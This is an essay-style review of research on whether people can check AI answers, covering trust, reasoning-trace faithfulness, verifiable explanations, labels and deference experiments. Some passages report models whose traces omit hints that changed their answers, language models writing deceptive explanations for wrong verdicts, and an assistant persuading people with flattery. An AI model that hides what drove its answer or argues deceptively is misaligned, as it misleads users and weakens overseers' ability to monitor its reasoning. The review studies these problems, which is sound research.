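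Some of Magnus's argument is dated. His examples come from ChatGPT 3.5, and an AI that links to its sources gives the reader a document to check. He also questions why anyone would consult a chatbot, and one fairly simple reason is that finding something can take much longer than confirming it. His point about style doesn't depend on which model he used, and it applies more strongly to better models because their wrong answers will read even more like an expert's.

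### Reliable but untrustworthy

These concerns may matter even if the AI is nearly always right. Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, accepts that generative AI is generally reliable but argues that we still shouldn't trust it.

Pritchard separates trust in people from trust in objects. To deserve trust as a person, an informant must at least believe what she tells you. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, a creationist gives good lessons on evolution because her job requires it. Her pupils can rely on the lessons, but Pritchard thinks they would feel betrayed if they found out she didn't believe them. In his view, generative AI has no beliefs, so we can trust it only in the way we trust objects such as parachutes.

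Here Pritchard requires safety, meaning that something couldn't easily have failed. A parachute that opens 99% of the time but nearly jams on every jump because of a design flaw is statistically reliable, but few people would trust it. He thinks knowledge works the same way. If you conclude from the enormous odds against your lottery ticket that it has lost, you are very probably right, but you don't know it. You would know if you had read the result in a respected newspaper, because it takes care not to print the wrong numbers.

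Pritchard thinks generative AI is like the flawed parachute. It can invent a source in an otherwise accurate answer, or describe one picture correctly and fail on another that looks identical to a human. A person who believes something only because an AI said it therefore doesn't know it, even if it is true. She can still gain knowledge by using the AI if she checks its answer independently.

One weakness in this argument is that it treats generative AI as a single source. Whether an answer could easily have been wrong surely depends on the question. A model that correctly names the capital of France however you phrase the question could not easily have been wrong about it, but the same model might easily be wrong about an obscure court case.

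Another objection is practical. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, imagine a task on which a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time. They think she should go with the AI when she is unsure, even though it will occasionally be wrong. Pritchard could agree that this is a good bet and still deny that it gives her knowledge, just as someone can make a good bet that a lottery ticket has lost without knowing that it has.

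### Can an AI say how it got its answer?

*Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) argues that a language model's explanation doesn't show how the model reached its answer. An explanation that did might help, because the reader could then judge the process. When you ask a model to explain an answer, it runs again and produces more text by the same word-by-word prediction, without looking up the calculations that produced the answer. According to Sarkar, asking for the answer and explanation in a single request may improve the answer, but the explanation is still just another output. He calls such text an "exoplanation" because it stands outside the process it appears to describe.

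He gives the example of the New York lawyers who submitted a legal brief with cases invented by ChatGPT. One of them had tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT whether they were real, and it replied that they were and that he could find them in legal databases. The lawyer treated this reply as if ChatGPT had looked the cases up, but it was only more text from the source he was trying to check.

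Sarkar thinks exoplanations can be useful. If an AI writes a spreadsheet formula for you, you need to know what the formula does, but it hardly matters how the network came up with it. He wants the AI to say that it can't explain its own behaviour, and then offer arguments for and against its answer.

His argument is most convincing for explanations that a model writes after its answer. A reasoning trace comes before the answer, so it could be part of how the model reaches it. In a faithful trace, according to *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), the information in the question reaches the answer through the trace. If the information bypasses the trace, the trace may look plausible and even match the answer without having produced it.

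Reasoning traces do affect answers. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers chose elements that three models included in more than 99% of their normal responses, then inserted text into the traces to steer the models away from those elements. With the inserted text, the Qwen models included the elements less than 15% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 kept them more often but still dropped them in most cases.

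But a trace that affects the answer can still leave out something important. Researchers test for this by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the trace mentions it. Young reports that an earlier study by Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39%.

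Young repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged it 39.7% of the time and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale 89.9% of the time. Training type and model family predicted this rate better than model size did. Using a simple keyword count, Young also found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of reasoning traces but only 28.6% of final answers. So a user who reads only the answer and its accompanying explanation will usually learn nothing about the hint, even when the trace mentions it.

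These percentages are rough, because three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart. The test also covers only influences that researchers planted, and it can't show whether the rest of the trace was accurate.

Even a trace that mentions everything may not show which parts mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of each step by letting the model continue 50 times from each point in its trace and counting how often it arrived at the same final answer. If $V$ is that rate before a step and $Q$ the rate after it, the step's importance is

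$$A = Q - V.$$

In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it had perhaps made an error in the problem setup and should check again, but this step changed nothing. Later it wrote, in much the same tone, that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. That step led it to a sign error and raised the rate from about 52% to about 94%.

Du and colleagues then asked other language models to pick out the important steps from the text. The more capable models beat a simple baseline but were well below the accuracy that the measurements allowed. Special training helped a lot for responses that ended in a wrong answer and much less for those that ended in a right one. Because the judges were language models, this is only indirect evidence about human readers, but people would have the same text to judge from.

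The models in these experiments were small. For one model, 24% of responses were already likely at the first step to end correctly, and switching on the mode that produces long traces raised that share to 61%. In those cases, the model had more or less settled on the answer before it wrote any reasoning. The gap between the written reasoning and the process that produces the answer may also grow, since OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better pretraining makes models better at reasoning without a written trace.

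### Reasons that readers can check

Suppose an AI tells you that 8,633 is not a prime number because it is 89 times 97. You can multiply 89 by 97 and be certain, even though the AI has no reputation to lose. The explanation proves the point even if it is unfaithful, for example because the AI found the factors by a different method from the one it describes or copied them from a table.

The case against Maynard's worry follows from Grice's point that an argument needn't rely on trust in the speaker. When an AI gives reasons a reader can test, she can check the argument. If it says only that 8,633 isn't prime, she has to trust it or look for factors herself.

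Now suppose the AI tells you that a drug is safe because three trials found no harm. The sentence has the same form, but you can't settle the matter by reading it. The trials may not exist, or there may be a fourth that did find harm. They may have been too small. If each trial had 100 patients and the drug seriously harms one patient in 500, the chance that none of the 300 patients was harmed is

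$$\left(\tfrac{499}{500}\right)^{300} \approx 0.55.$$

So three trials of that size would usually miss the danger. A careful reader may think to ask how big the trials were, but she can't find out from the explanation.

Fok and Weld generalize from this difference, arguing that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the answer. Their standard example is a maze. If an AI says only that there is a way through, you have to trust it or solve the maze yourself, but if it also draws the path, you can check the answer by tracing it. They compare this to a class of problems in computer science whose solutions can be checked quickly but may take an enormous amount of time to find.

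The form of an explanation matters less than whether the reader can use it to check the answer. Suppose an AI answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the supporting sentence in a trusted encyclopedia. If the encyclopedia deserves that trust, the sentence settles the question. But suppose the AI labels a film review positive and highlights its praise for the special effects, when the reviewer later calls the film terrible. Even if the highlighting accurately shows what led the AI to its answer, it will mislead anyone who doesn't read the rest of the review.

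Fok and Weld support their claim with a table of 29 tasks from earlier studies. They look for cases in which a person and an AI together did better than either alone. They judge that the explanations let people verify the AI's answer in five tasks, and all five showed this benefit. Only three of the other 24 showed anything like it, and in those three, people did just as well when they saw the AI's answer and confidence score without an explanation. But Fok and Weld sorted studies whose results were already known, so the table illustrates their theory better than it tests it.

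They also recognise that verification can be partial and can work in one direction only. An AI that highlights 90% of the way through a maze has still saved you most of the work. If its path goes through a wall, there may be another path that doesn't. Similarly, if the AI had said that 8,633 isn't prime because it is 87 times 99, you could have worked out that 87 times 99 is 8,613. But you would be wrong to reject the claim, because 8,633 still isn't prime.

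Fok and Weld think verifiability matters more than faithfulness for a single decision. They point out that people often reach an answer by intuition and justify it afterwards, and that such a justification can be perfectly good. They grant that faithful explanations may help someone learn over time what an AI is good at.

Faithfulness probably matters most where the reader can't check the reasons. If the AI called the drug safe because the user's question suggested she hoped it was, an explanation citing three trials would hide the fact that should make her doubt the answer. A hidden influence like that would make no difference in the case of 8,633, because the reader can check the arithmetic. The experiments on hints and the argument from arithmetic are compatible because they apply to different explanations. Many of the questions people ask an AI are more like the one about the drug.

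### Whether checking is worth the effort

A reader who can check an explanation may still not bother. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. A simplified version shows how this might work. Suppose a right answer is worth $b$ to the reader, she thinks the AI is wrong with probability $q$, and checking takes effort worth $c$ and always leads her to the right answer. Checking is worthwhile if

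$$q\,b > c.$$

If a user thinks the AI is wrong one time in five and a right answer earns her 50 cents, checking is worth up to 10 cents of effort. If a right answer earns her only one cent, checking is worth at most a fifth of a cent, and she may as well accept whatever the AI says.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right about 80% of the time. In some conditions it also highlighted its path, and when its answer was wrong, the path went through a wall. The mazes ranged from 10 by 10 squares to 50 by 50.

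The highlighted path didn't reduce overreliance in the small mazes, which participants could solve easily anyway, so the path saved them little work. The researchers had predicted that it would reduce overreliance in the medium-sized and largest mazes, but they found a clear reduction only in the largest.

The form of the explanation made a large difference. Some participants got the path as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right", instead of a highlighted line. The list contained the same information, but they had to trace it through the maze themselves. They accepted more wrong answers than people who saw the line, and about as many as people who got no explanation. When the researchers coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw that version.

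Participants also accepted fewer wrong answers when each maze was worth 50 cents rather than one cent. In the last study, people valued explanations more when they were easier to follow and when the mazes were harder.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people stop paying attention when an AI offers an explanation. But explanations are unusually easy to check in a maze, because anyone can recognise a wall and the simulated AI never gave a wrong answer with a path that looked right. A language model may give a wrong answer with several paragraphs of explanation that contain no obvious error, and reading them closely is more like following the list of directions.

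Maynard could also be partly right even about explanations that readers can check, because checking takes effort. The reader in the Bayes example should think the AI has a 49.5% chance of being wrong. If its fluency leads her to put the chance at 33%, she will value a check on a 50-cent question at about 17 cents instead of 25. If checking takes 20 cents' worth of effort, she will skip a check that was worth making. The same misjudgment probably wouldn't stop her from multiplying 89 by 97, because that takes so little effort.

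## Do people weigh an AI's record and its reasons?

Researchers can test whether people check a text's source by varying only the stated source, and whether they check its reasons by varying only the reasons. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) did both in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*. They gave people advice on everyday moral dilemmas and asked whether those who followed it found the reasons convincing or were deferring to the AI.

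### The same advice from a philosopher and a chatbot

Landes and colleagues showed 189 people in the UK six dilemmas, each with four sentences of advice. In one dilemma, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it would fetch $300 online. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but some participants believed it came from Frederick Shields, "who holds a PhD in philosophy". The advice favoured the selfish option for some participants and the generous option for others. Everyone then marked on a 100-point scale what they thought should be done.

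People who read the selfish advice answered 13 to 15 points closer to the selfish end than people who read the generous advice, depending on the supposed adviser. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than ChatGPT (58 against 51 out of 100) and, when the advice was generous, as more trustworthy. But his advice had no detectably greater influence on their answers than ChatGPT's.

This result is weak evidence on its own. The two advisers differed in influence by about 2 points, but the published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval from about 9 points in one direction to 13 in the other. The study could therefore have missed a difference nearly as large as the effect of the advice itself.

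Other studies make this result more believable. Across four studies in a dissertation on moral advice, Wolff found no meaningful difference between the influence of AI and human advisers. In *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), 6,896 people in 12 countries generally trusted human advisers more but still tended to move their judgments towards an AI's advice. We therefore learn little about how much an AI's advice will influence people by asking how much they trust it.

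### Does it help to label a message as AI-written?

The European Union's AI Act requires labels on AI-generated content, and supporters of such rules hope labels will make readers think more critically. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, tested this on 1,601 Americans. Each participant read an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. The researchers attributed the message to "an expert AI model" or to a human policy expert, or named no author.

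The messages moved participants' support for the policies by nearly 10 points out of 100 on average. The AI label changed this effect by 0.1 points compared with no label, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 2.0, so it is unlikely to have removed more than about a fifth of the effect. Compared with the human label, it reduced the effect by 1 point, but the difference was not statistically significant. Of the participants who saw a label, 92% accepted it, so people overlooking or disbelieving the labels doesn't explain the small differences. Older participants did react somewhat worse to the AI label than to the human one.

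The label called the AI an expert, so it may not have made people wary. The researchers had also corrected the factual errors in the messages. A plain "AI-generated" label on a message with mistakes might have more effect. Also, 31% of the people who saw no label guessed that an AI wrote the message.

Some earlier studies did find that labels matter. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of this research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive if they believed an AI had written them, especially when the alternative was a human expert. But Gallegos and colleagues point out that people's opinion of a political message doesn't necessarily match its effect on their views. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* reports that readers doubted headlines with an AI label even if the headlines were true or written by humans. Headlines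 come without supporting reasons, so their source may matter more to readers.

Studies of AI conversations about conspiracy theories have given conflicting results. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found no evidence that an AI persuaded people less when they thought they were talking to a human expert. They infer that the facts and evidence persuaded people. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, used a similar method for conspiracy theories about COVID-19. Belief fell by about 7 points out of 100 when participants knew they were talking to an AI, and by about 13 when they thought they were talking to a person, such as a journalist or a student. The researchers had expected the AI label to help, because people might feel less judged by a machine.

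Ballot and colleagues suggest that people are warier of AI on health questions, which matter to them personally, and that the reputation of chatbots may have worsened since the earlier study. Participants also saw the supposed human as more neutral. But the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. If such people are also harder to persuade, excluding them would make the human label look more effective than it was. Their initial beliefs were similar to those of the other participants, but that doesn't show they were equally open to persuasion.

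Some other evidence supports the idea that AI labels matter more for health. According to the review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, Ji and Zhang found that an AI label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, though strong arguments partly made up for it. By contrast, in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, a misleading text about trickle-down economics influenced readers whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or a human.

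### When a bad record matters

A source's track record is better evidence of its reliability than a label, which only identifies the kind of source. Landes and colleagues tested whether people use this evidence. They told 490 participants that they were helping to test a new system called AdviceAI, which was really GPT-4o with special instructions. It gave some participants useful advice and others advice that was often absurd. When one participant asked about teammates not doing their share, it told them to hold daily interpretive dance sessions and keep at least three kinds of potted plant in the workspace.

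Participants rated the quality of the useful version's advice at 38 and the absurd version's at −33, on a scale from −50 to 50. They then returned to a dilemma they had answered at the start, this time with four sensible-looking sentences of advice that supposedly came from AdviceAI. The earlier participants had read the same advice.

A bad record didn't detectably reduce the AI's influence. The selfish and generous advice moved people's answers about 24 points apart when AdviceAI had been useful, and about 29 points apart when it had been absurd. The confidence interval implies that a bad record could have narrowed the gap by 5 points at most, so this result is more informative than the comparison with the philosopher. Yet participants who had seen the absurd version said afterwards that they were less willing to follow its advice.

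We can't yet conclude that people ignore an AI's record, because AdviceAI's bad advice was obviously bad. Anyone who had seen it knew what a failure looked like and could see that the advice about the laptop was different. You can likewise recognize a good point from a colleague who sometimes talks nonsense. The record is much more useful when good and bad advice look alike.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied this harder case in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability. People in a trial run had answered only 47% of these correctly. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or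 never. The researchers tested how this record affected the assistant's influence in the fifth.

The record mattered when participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. They accepted 67% of answers from an assistant that had always been right and 21% from one that had always been wrong. When participants never learned the correct answers, the assistant that had always been right persuaded them 38% of the time and the one that had always been wrong 48%. Jones and colleagues treat the two as equally persuasive. Four conversations with an assistant that was always wrong had not made these participants more careful.

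Participants relied heavily on the assistant from the beginning and became more careful only when they saw it make mistakes. In another experiment with feedback, people accepted advice from an AI 83% of the time and from other participants 65% of the time, and a good record helped the AI more than it helped the humans. A good record could also mislead people. An assistant that had been right four times could still persuade them of a wrong answer in the fifth conversation.

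People can therefore apply the source check to an AI, but they need to find out when it was wrong. Outside an experiment, there is often nobody to point out the mistakes that look like good answers, which are the ones people most need to know about. The experiments suggest that without this information, people start by relying on the AI and have little reason to stop.

### Good reasons, no reasons and absurd reasons

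If an AI's reputation has little to do with its influence, people may be following its reasons instead. Landes and colleagues tested this with 663 people, who all first used the helpful version of AdviceAI. It then recommended the selfish option in one of the dilemmas. Some participants read the same reasons as before, for instance that the extra $100 from selling the laptop online could pay for education and that the uncle would probably understand. Others read the recommendation without reasons, plus a neutral restatement of the dilemma to make the text about as long. A third group read absurd reasons, including that laptops can become sentient and that "mythical fortune-telling squirrels" favoured the higher price.

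The bare recommendation moved people's answers about 7 points towards the selfish option on the 100-point scale. The version with good reasons moved them about 10 points, judging by the published averages, but the difference was not statistically significant. The absurd reasons moved people about 7 points the other way, towards keeping the promise to the uncle.

Landes and colleagues conclude that people mostly defer to the AI but look over each piece of advice for signs that something is wrong. If the advice "seems good enough", they accept it without considering whether its reasons are convincing. Landes and colleagues compare this to skimming AI-written code for obvious errors, then running it to see if it works. This would also explain why a bad record had no effect, since the advice participants saw at the end contained nothing obviously wrong.

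If this is right, people still check arguments, but mainly to reject bad advice. A good reason would then have no more effect than the empty reasons in Langer's photocopier experiment had when the favour was small, but an absurd one would make people stop and think. However, the researchers had not predicted that absurd reasons would push people in the opposite direction, and they advise caution about that result.

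The participants, however, largely said that the AI hadn't affected their answers, and they rejected the idea that its recommendation was in itself a reason to change them. Those who read good reasons reported more rethinking than those who read none, even though their answers hadn't changed detectably more. That fits the view that people don't know very well what persuaded them, but we would also expect it if good reasons had a real effect that the study was too small to detect.

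The study was too small to rule out a fairly large effect. By a rough calculation from the published statistics, good reasons had a 3-point advantage over no reasons, with a 95% interval from about −1 to 7. That range includes both no advantage and one large enough to double the effect of a bare recommendation.

### The trolley problem

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) provide better evidence that reasons added little, in *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*. They asked people whether it would be right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. Before answering, each participant read advice for or against sacrificing one life to save five. ChatGPT had written the advice in December 2022, but some participants believed it came from a moral adviser. Some participants read the advice with ChatGPT's argument, and others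 read it with the argument deleted. The analysis covered the 1,269 people who could correctly say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was.

The table shows the percentage who thought it would be right to push the stranger.

| Supposed adviser | Argument included? | Advice to sacrifice one | Advice not to |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% |
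| Moral adviser | Yes | 75% | 18% |
| Moral adviser | No | 78% | 19% |

The advice had a large effect, but neither including an argument nor changing who supposedly gave the advice made a statistically significant difference. When ChatGPT recommended the sacrifice, slightly fewer people agreed if it gave an argument than if it didn't. If the two groups were about the same size, the confidence interval for this difference runs from about 16 percentage points fewer to 2 points more, so the argument is unlikely to have increased agreement by much.

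Krügel and colleagues think people found the dilemma distressing and took any advice as an easy way out. Participants rated the advice as more plausible when it came with an argument, but were no more likely to follow it. They also considered ChatGPT less of a moral authority than the human adviser. Yet among those who followed the advice, people who thought it came from ChatGPT rated it more plausible than people who thought the same words came from a person. Krügel and colleagues interpret this as rationalisation, in which people who couldn't tell themselves they had listened to an authority told themselves that the advice made sense. These participants may instead have expected less from a chatbot and been pleasantly surprised.

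### When the reader already knows the reasons

In both experiments, the question already contained the main reason for the recommendation. Readers could see that five lives are more than one in the trolley problem and that $300 is more than $200 in the laptop question, where even the version "without reasons" repeated both prices. A recommendation to sell online could prompt a reader to give the extra money more weight. She would then be changing her mind because of a reason the AI hadn't stated, but the results would look the same as if she were deferring to the AI.

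The experiments can't rule this out, because an adviser can add little to moral dilemmas of this kind. They are hard because the considerations conflict, and the reader usually knows those considerations already. An adviser can often add more on factual questions. Someone who doesn't know why a physics answer is right may learn it from an explanation, but being told only "the answer is A" gives her no reasoning to consider.

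Jones and colleagues made nearly this comparison. In one of their experiments, some participants discussed a question with the AI assistant, while others saw only which answer it considered correct. The conversations were substantially more persuasive. This counts against the idea that a bare recommendation always works as well as a reasoned one, but the conversations contained more than reasons. Flattery was more closely associated with success than any other tactic the researchers examined.

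Participants also showed little sign of being able to tell good arguments from bad ones. Arguing for the truth made the assistant more persuasive only when participants had been very confident of their first answer. People resisted bad arguments much better in the experiments by Trouche and colleagues, but participants in this study were often unsure of their answers, and the assistant could reply to their objections.

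### False explanations of news headlines

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) test more directly what an explanation adds to an answer. They asked 589 Americans to rate news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI then gave its verdict, and participants could change their rating. Some participants saw only a verdict, such as "This is false". Others also saw an explanation by GPT-3, an early language model. When the verdict was wrong, GPT-3 had still written an argument for it, as the model in Palod and colleagues' experiment did for wrong answers to exam problems.

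The published regression gives these average final ratings.

| What the AI provided | True headlines | False headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdict | 3.62 | 1.68 |
| Right verdict and explanation | 3.77 | 1.61 |
| Wrong verdict | 2.61 | 2.39 |
| Wrong verdict and explanation | 2.36 | 2.64 |

The explanations strengthened the effect of the verdict whether it was right or wrong. Wrong verdicts alone caused most of the shift in ratings in the wrong direction, and deceptive explanations added another quarter of a point. People who saw wrong verdicts without explanations still believed the true headlines slightly more than the false ones, while those who also saw deceptive explanations believed the false ones more.

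This is evidence that reasons can add something, but they don't always. Danry and colleagues also tested 610 people on trivia statements, and the deceptive explanations had no clear effect beyond that of the wrong verdict.

Participants who said they trusted AI were more easily misled when it gave wrong verdicts without explanations, which suggests that trust affects deference in some situations. But the researchers measured trust after the task, so it may partly reflect how convincing participants had found the AI. Trust made no clear difference to how much explanations added to the effect of the verdicts. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did not do noticeably better against deceptive explanations of false headlines, although Maynard expects knowledge to help. They rated their own knowledge, however, and a test might have given a different result.

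### Are deceptive explanations more persuasive than honest ones?

Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's minds more than honest ones did, though they hadn't planned this comparison. They suggest that false explanations, like false news, may be more novel or emotional, but there is a simpler explanation for the result.

Suppose someone rates a false headline 2 on a scale from 1 to 5 before seeing an AI's explanation. An honest explanation can lower her rating by at most 1 point, while a deceptive one can raise it by up to 3. If she moves a quarter of the way towards the end of the scale that each explanation supports, the honest one lowers her rating by 0.25 points and the deceptive one raises it by 0.75. The deceptive explanation will seem three times as persuasive, even though she gave both the same weight.

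The published averages allow a rough check of whether this happened. According to the appendix, honest explanations of headlines changed ratings by 0.39 points on average and deceptive ones by 0.68. These figures and the final ratings in the table imply that people rated true headlines 1.1 to 1.4 points above false ones before any feedback. On average, an honest explanation could therefore have moved ratings by about 1.4 points before they reached the end of the scale, and a deceptive one by about 2.6. Both kinds moved ratings a little over a quarter of the possible distance.

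This calculation is only approximate because it treats every change as a move towards the AI's verdict and combines figures from separate analyses. But it suggests that honest explanations had less effect mainly because they left less to correct. The results give no good reason to think that deceptive explanations are inherently more persuasive than honest ones, though they are still worrying if people give both the same weight.

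### Which flaws people notice

Danry and colleagues call some of the deceptive explanations logically invalid, meaning that they wouldn't support the AI's verdict even if they were true. In an invented example, an AI calls a headline about a city banning bicycles true "because many people there cycle to work". When the headline was false, people believed it about 0.2 points less after an invalid explanation than after a valid one. This difference is nearly as large as the increase in belief from adding a deceptive explanation to the wrong verdict. Participants apparently saw that the reason didn't support the verdict and gave the reason little weight, but the verdict itself still influenced them.

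When the headline was true and the AI called it false, invalid explanations worked about as well as valid ones. Danry and colleagues think convincing people of something false is harder than making them doubt something true, so it takes better logic. The evidence for this is thin because the study used only 28 headlines, each with one deceptive explanation. The valid and invalid explanations were about different headlines, so something other than logic may have made some of them more convincing.

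In these experiments, the argument check exposed absurd reasons and sometimes reasons that didn't support the conclusion. A reader can notice either flaw without knowing much about the subject, but a false explanation can avoid both. Danry and colleagues imagine an AI that blames vaccine production for the climate crisis on the grounds that lyophilisation and chromatography release greenhouse gases. Manufacturers do use both processes, but there is no evidence that the emissions are significant. As with the three drug trials, a reader can't find that out from the explanation.

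## Do explanations help people tell right AI answers from wrong ones?

Danry and colleagues found that explanations could make people follow an AI's verdict more closely, whether it was right or wrong. If an AI is nearly always right, people who follow it more closely will make fewer mistakes, even if its explanations don't help them tell which answers to doubt.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) argued that earlier studies had made explanations look more useful than they were. In almost all the studies they reviewed, people did better with an AI's help than alone, but worse than the AI did by itself. For example, people detecting fake hotel reviews were 51% accurate unaided and 75% accurate with help from an AI that was 87% accurate on its own.

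In experiments with 1,626 people, Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as the participants. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether or not it was right. This made them more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Overall, they were about as accurate as people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence in that answer.

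### Sensitivity and the acceptance threshold

Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones from a general readiness to accept. Let $H$ be the share of right answers that people accept and $F$ the share of wrong answers that they accept. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)].$$

The function $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. It turns 31% into −0.5, 50% into 0, 69% into 0.5 and 84% into 1. The sensitivity, $d'$, is zero if people accept wrong answers as often as right ones, and grows as they get better at telling the two apart. The acceptance threshold, $c$, falls as people become more willing to accept answers, right or wrong.

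Suppose someone accepts 69% of an AI's right answers and 31% of its wrong ones, so that $d'$ is 1 and $c$ is 0. With explanations, she accepts 84% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones. Her $d'$ is still 1, but her $c$ has dropped to −0.5. The explanations have made her more willing to accept answers without making her better at telling right ones from wrong ones. If the AI is right half the time, the share of answers she judges correctly falls slightly, from 69% to 67%. If it is right nine times out of ten, that share rises from 69% to 81%.

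An explanation supports vigilance if it raises $d'$. If it lowers the threshold $c$ without changing $d'$, it merely persuades. An explanation can also raise $d'$ and lower $c$ together. A lower threshold isn't always a mistake, since it makes sense to accept more answers from an AI that is usually right.

### Hard science problems

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati's experiment with exam problems suits these measures because its participants mostly couldn't solve the problems themselves. About 25 people saw each kind of explanation, and one group read arguments both for and against the AI's answer. The values of $d'$ and $c$ in the table are calculated from the published shares of right and wrong answers that each group accepted.

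| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| One-sided explanation | 74% | 58% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Reasoning trace | 75% | 54% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative". Both were persuasive, since they lowered the threshold for accepting an answer. But "not informative" doesn't fit the traces very well. People who read them accepted 15 percentage points more of the right answers than people who saw only the answer, and no more of the wrong ones. The phrase fits one-sided explanations better, because they raised acceptance of wrong answers by 4 points, though they also raised acceptance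 of right answers by 14.

Palod and colleagues use "false trust" to mean the share of accepted answers that were wrong. In their results, this share was highest when people saw no explanation (47%). It was 44% with one-sided explanations, 42% with traces and 41% with arguments for and against. Yet they write that traces and one-sided explanations increased false trust.

Their statistical tests compare each group with the one that read arguments on both sides. People who saw only the answer had 28% lower odds of judging it correctly (p = 0.032). When the AI was wrong, people who read a one-sided explanation had 1.7 times the odds of accepting its answer (p = 0.017). These are the best-supported differences in accuracy and acceptance, but with 15 comparisons, one p-value this low could easily arise by chance.

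Palod and colleagues didn't publish a test comparing traces or one-sided explanations with the answer alone. A rough calculation from their figures gives a gain in $d'$ of 0.42 for traces (95% interval about −0.1 to 0.9) and 0.28 for one-sided explanations (about −0.2 to 0.8). These intervals are too wide to show whether the explanations are informative. The drops in $c$ are nearly as uncertain.

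The two-sided explanations seem distinctive because they raised sensitivity without lowering the threshold. People who saw them judged about 60% of the answers correctly, as did people who saw the traces.

### When an explanation feels helpful

After judging each answer, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached that answer. They were most likely to say yes for the one-sided explanations (83%), although the model that wrote those had no part in finding the answers. Only 57% said yes for the traces, which the answering model had produced while working out the answer.

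The counts here are reconstructed from the published percentages for traces. When participants found the trace helpful, they accepted most answers, whether right (55 of 62) or wrong (43 of 51). When they didn't find it helpful, they accepted 20 of 38 right answers and 11 of 49 wrong ones. Their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, measured by $d'$, was about 0.2 when they found the trace helpful and about 0.8 when they didn't.

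The group's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones therefore seems to have come mostly from cases where participants found the trace unsatisfying. A reader who gets lost in a page of algebra, or notices the model doubling back, may doubt the answer for that reason, and a smooth summary would remove that reason. But participants judged the answer before they rated the trace. Some may have rejected an answer for other reasons and then called the trace unhelpful because they thought it had led to a mistake.

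The effect of explanations also depended on participants' own knowledge. Those who said they couldn't solve a problem judged 47% of the answers correctly with no explanation, 51% with a one-sided one and 59% with a trace. Those who said they knew the answer immediately did best with no explanation (80%) and worse with a trace (64%) or arguments on both sides (62%). These subgroups are small, but it is plausible that reading a long text can lead people to misjudge answers they would otherwise have judged correctly.

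Even the highest sensitivity in this experiment is low. Suppose that an AI is right nine times out of ten, and that accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one. A reader with a $d'$ of 0.57 should accept almost every answer, because her doubts are too unreliable to act on. With a $d'$ of 2, she could reject nearly half of the wrong answers while rejecting fewer than 2% of the right ones.

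### Explanations, sources and contradictions

A much larger experiment gives clearer evidence about the threshold. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 308 people answered factual questions such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. Before answering, they saw a response from an AI called Theta, which was right half the time. The response could include an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither. ChatGPT wrote the explanations for both right and wrong answers.

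The published results count how often participants gave the same answer as Theta, and $d'$ and $c$ again follow from those shares.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
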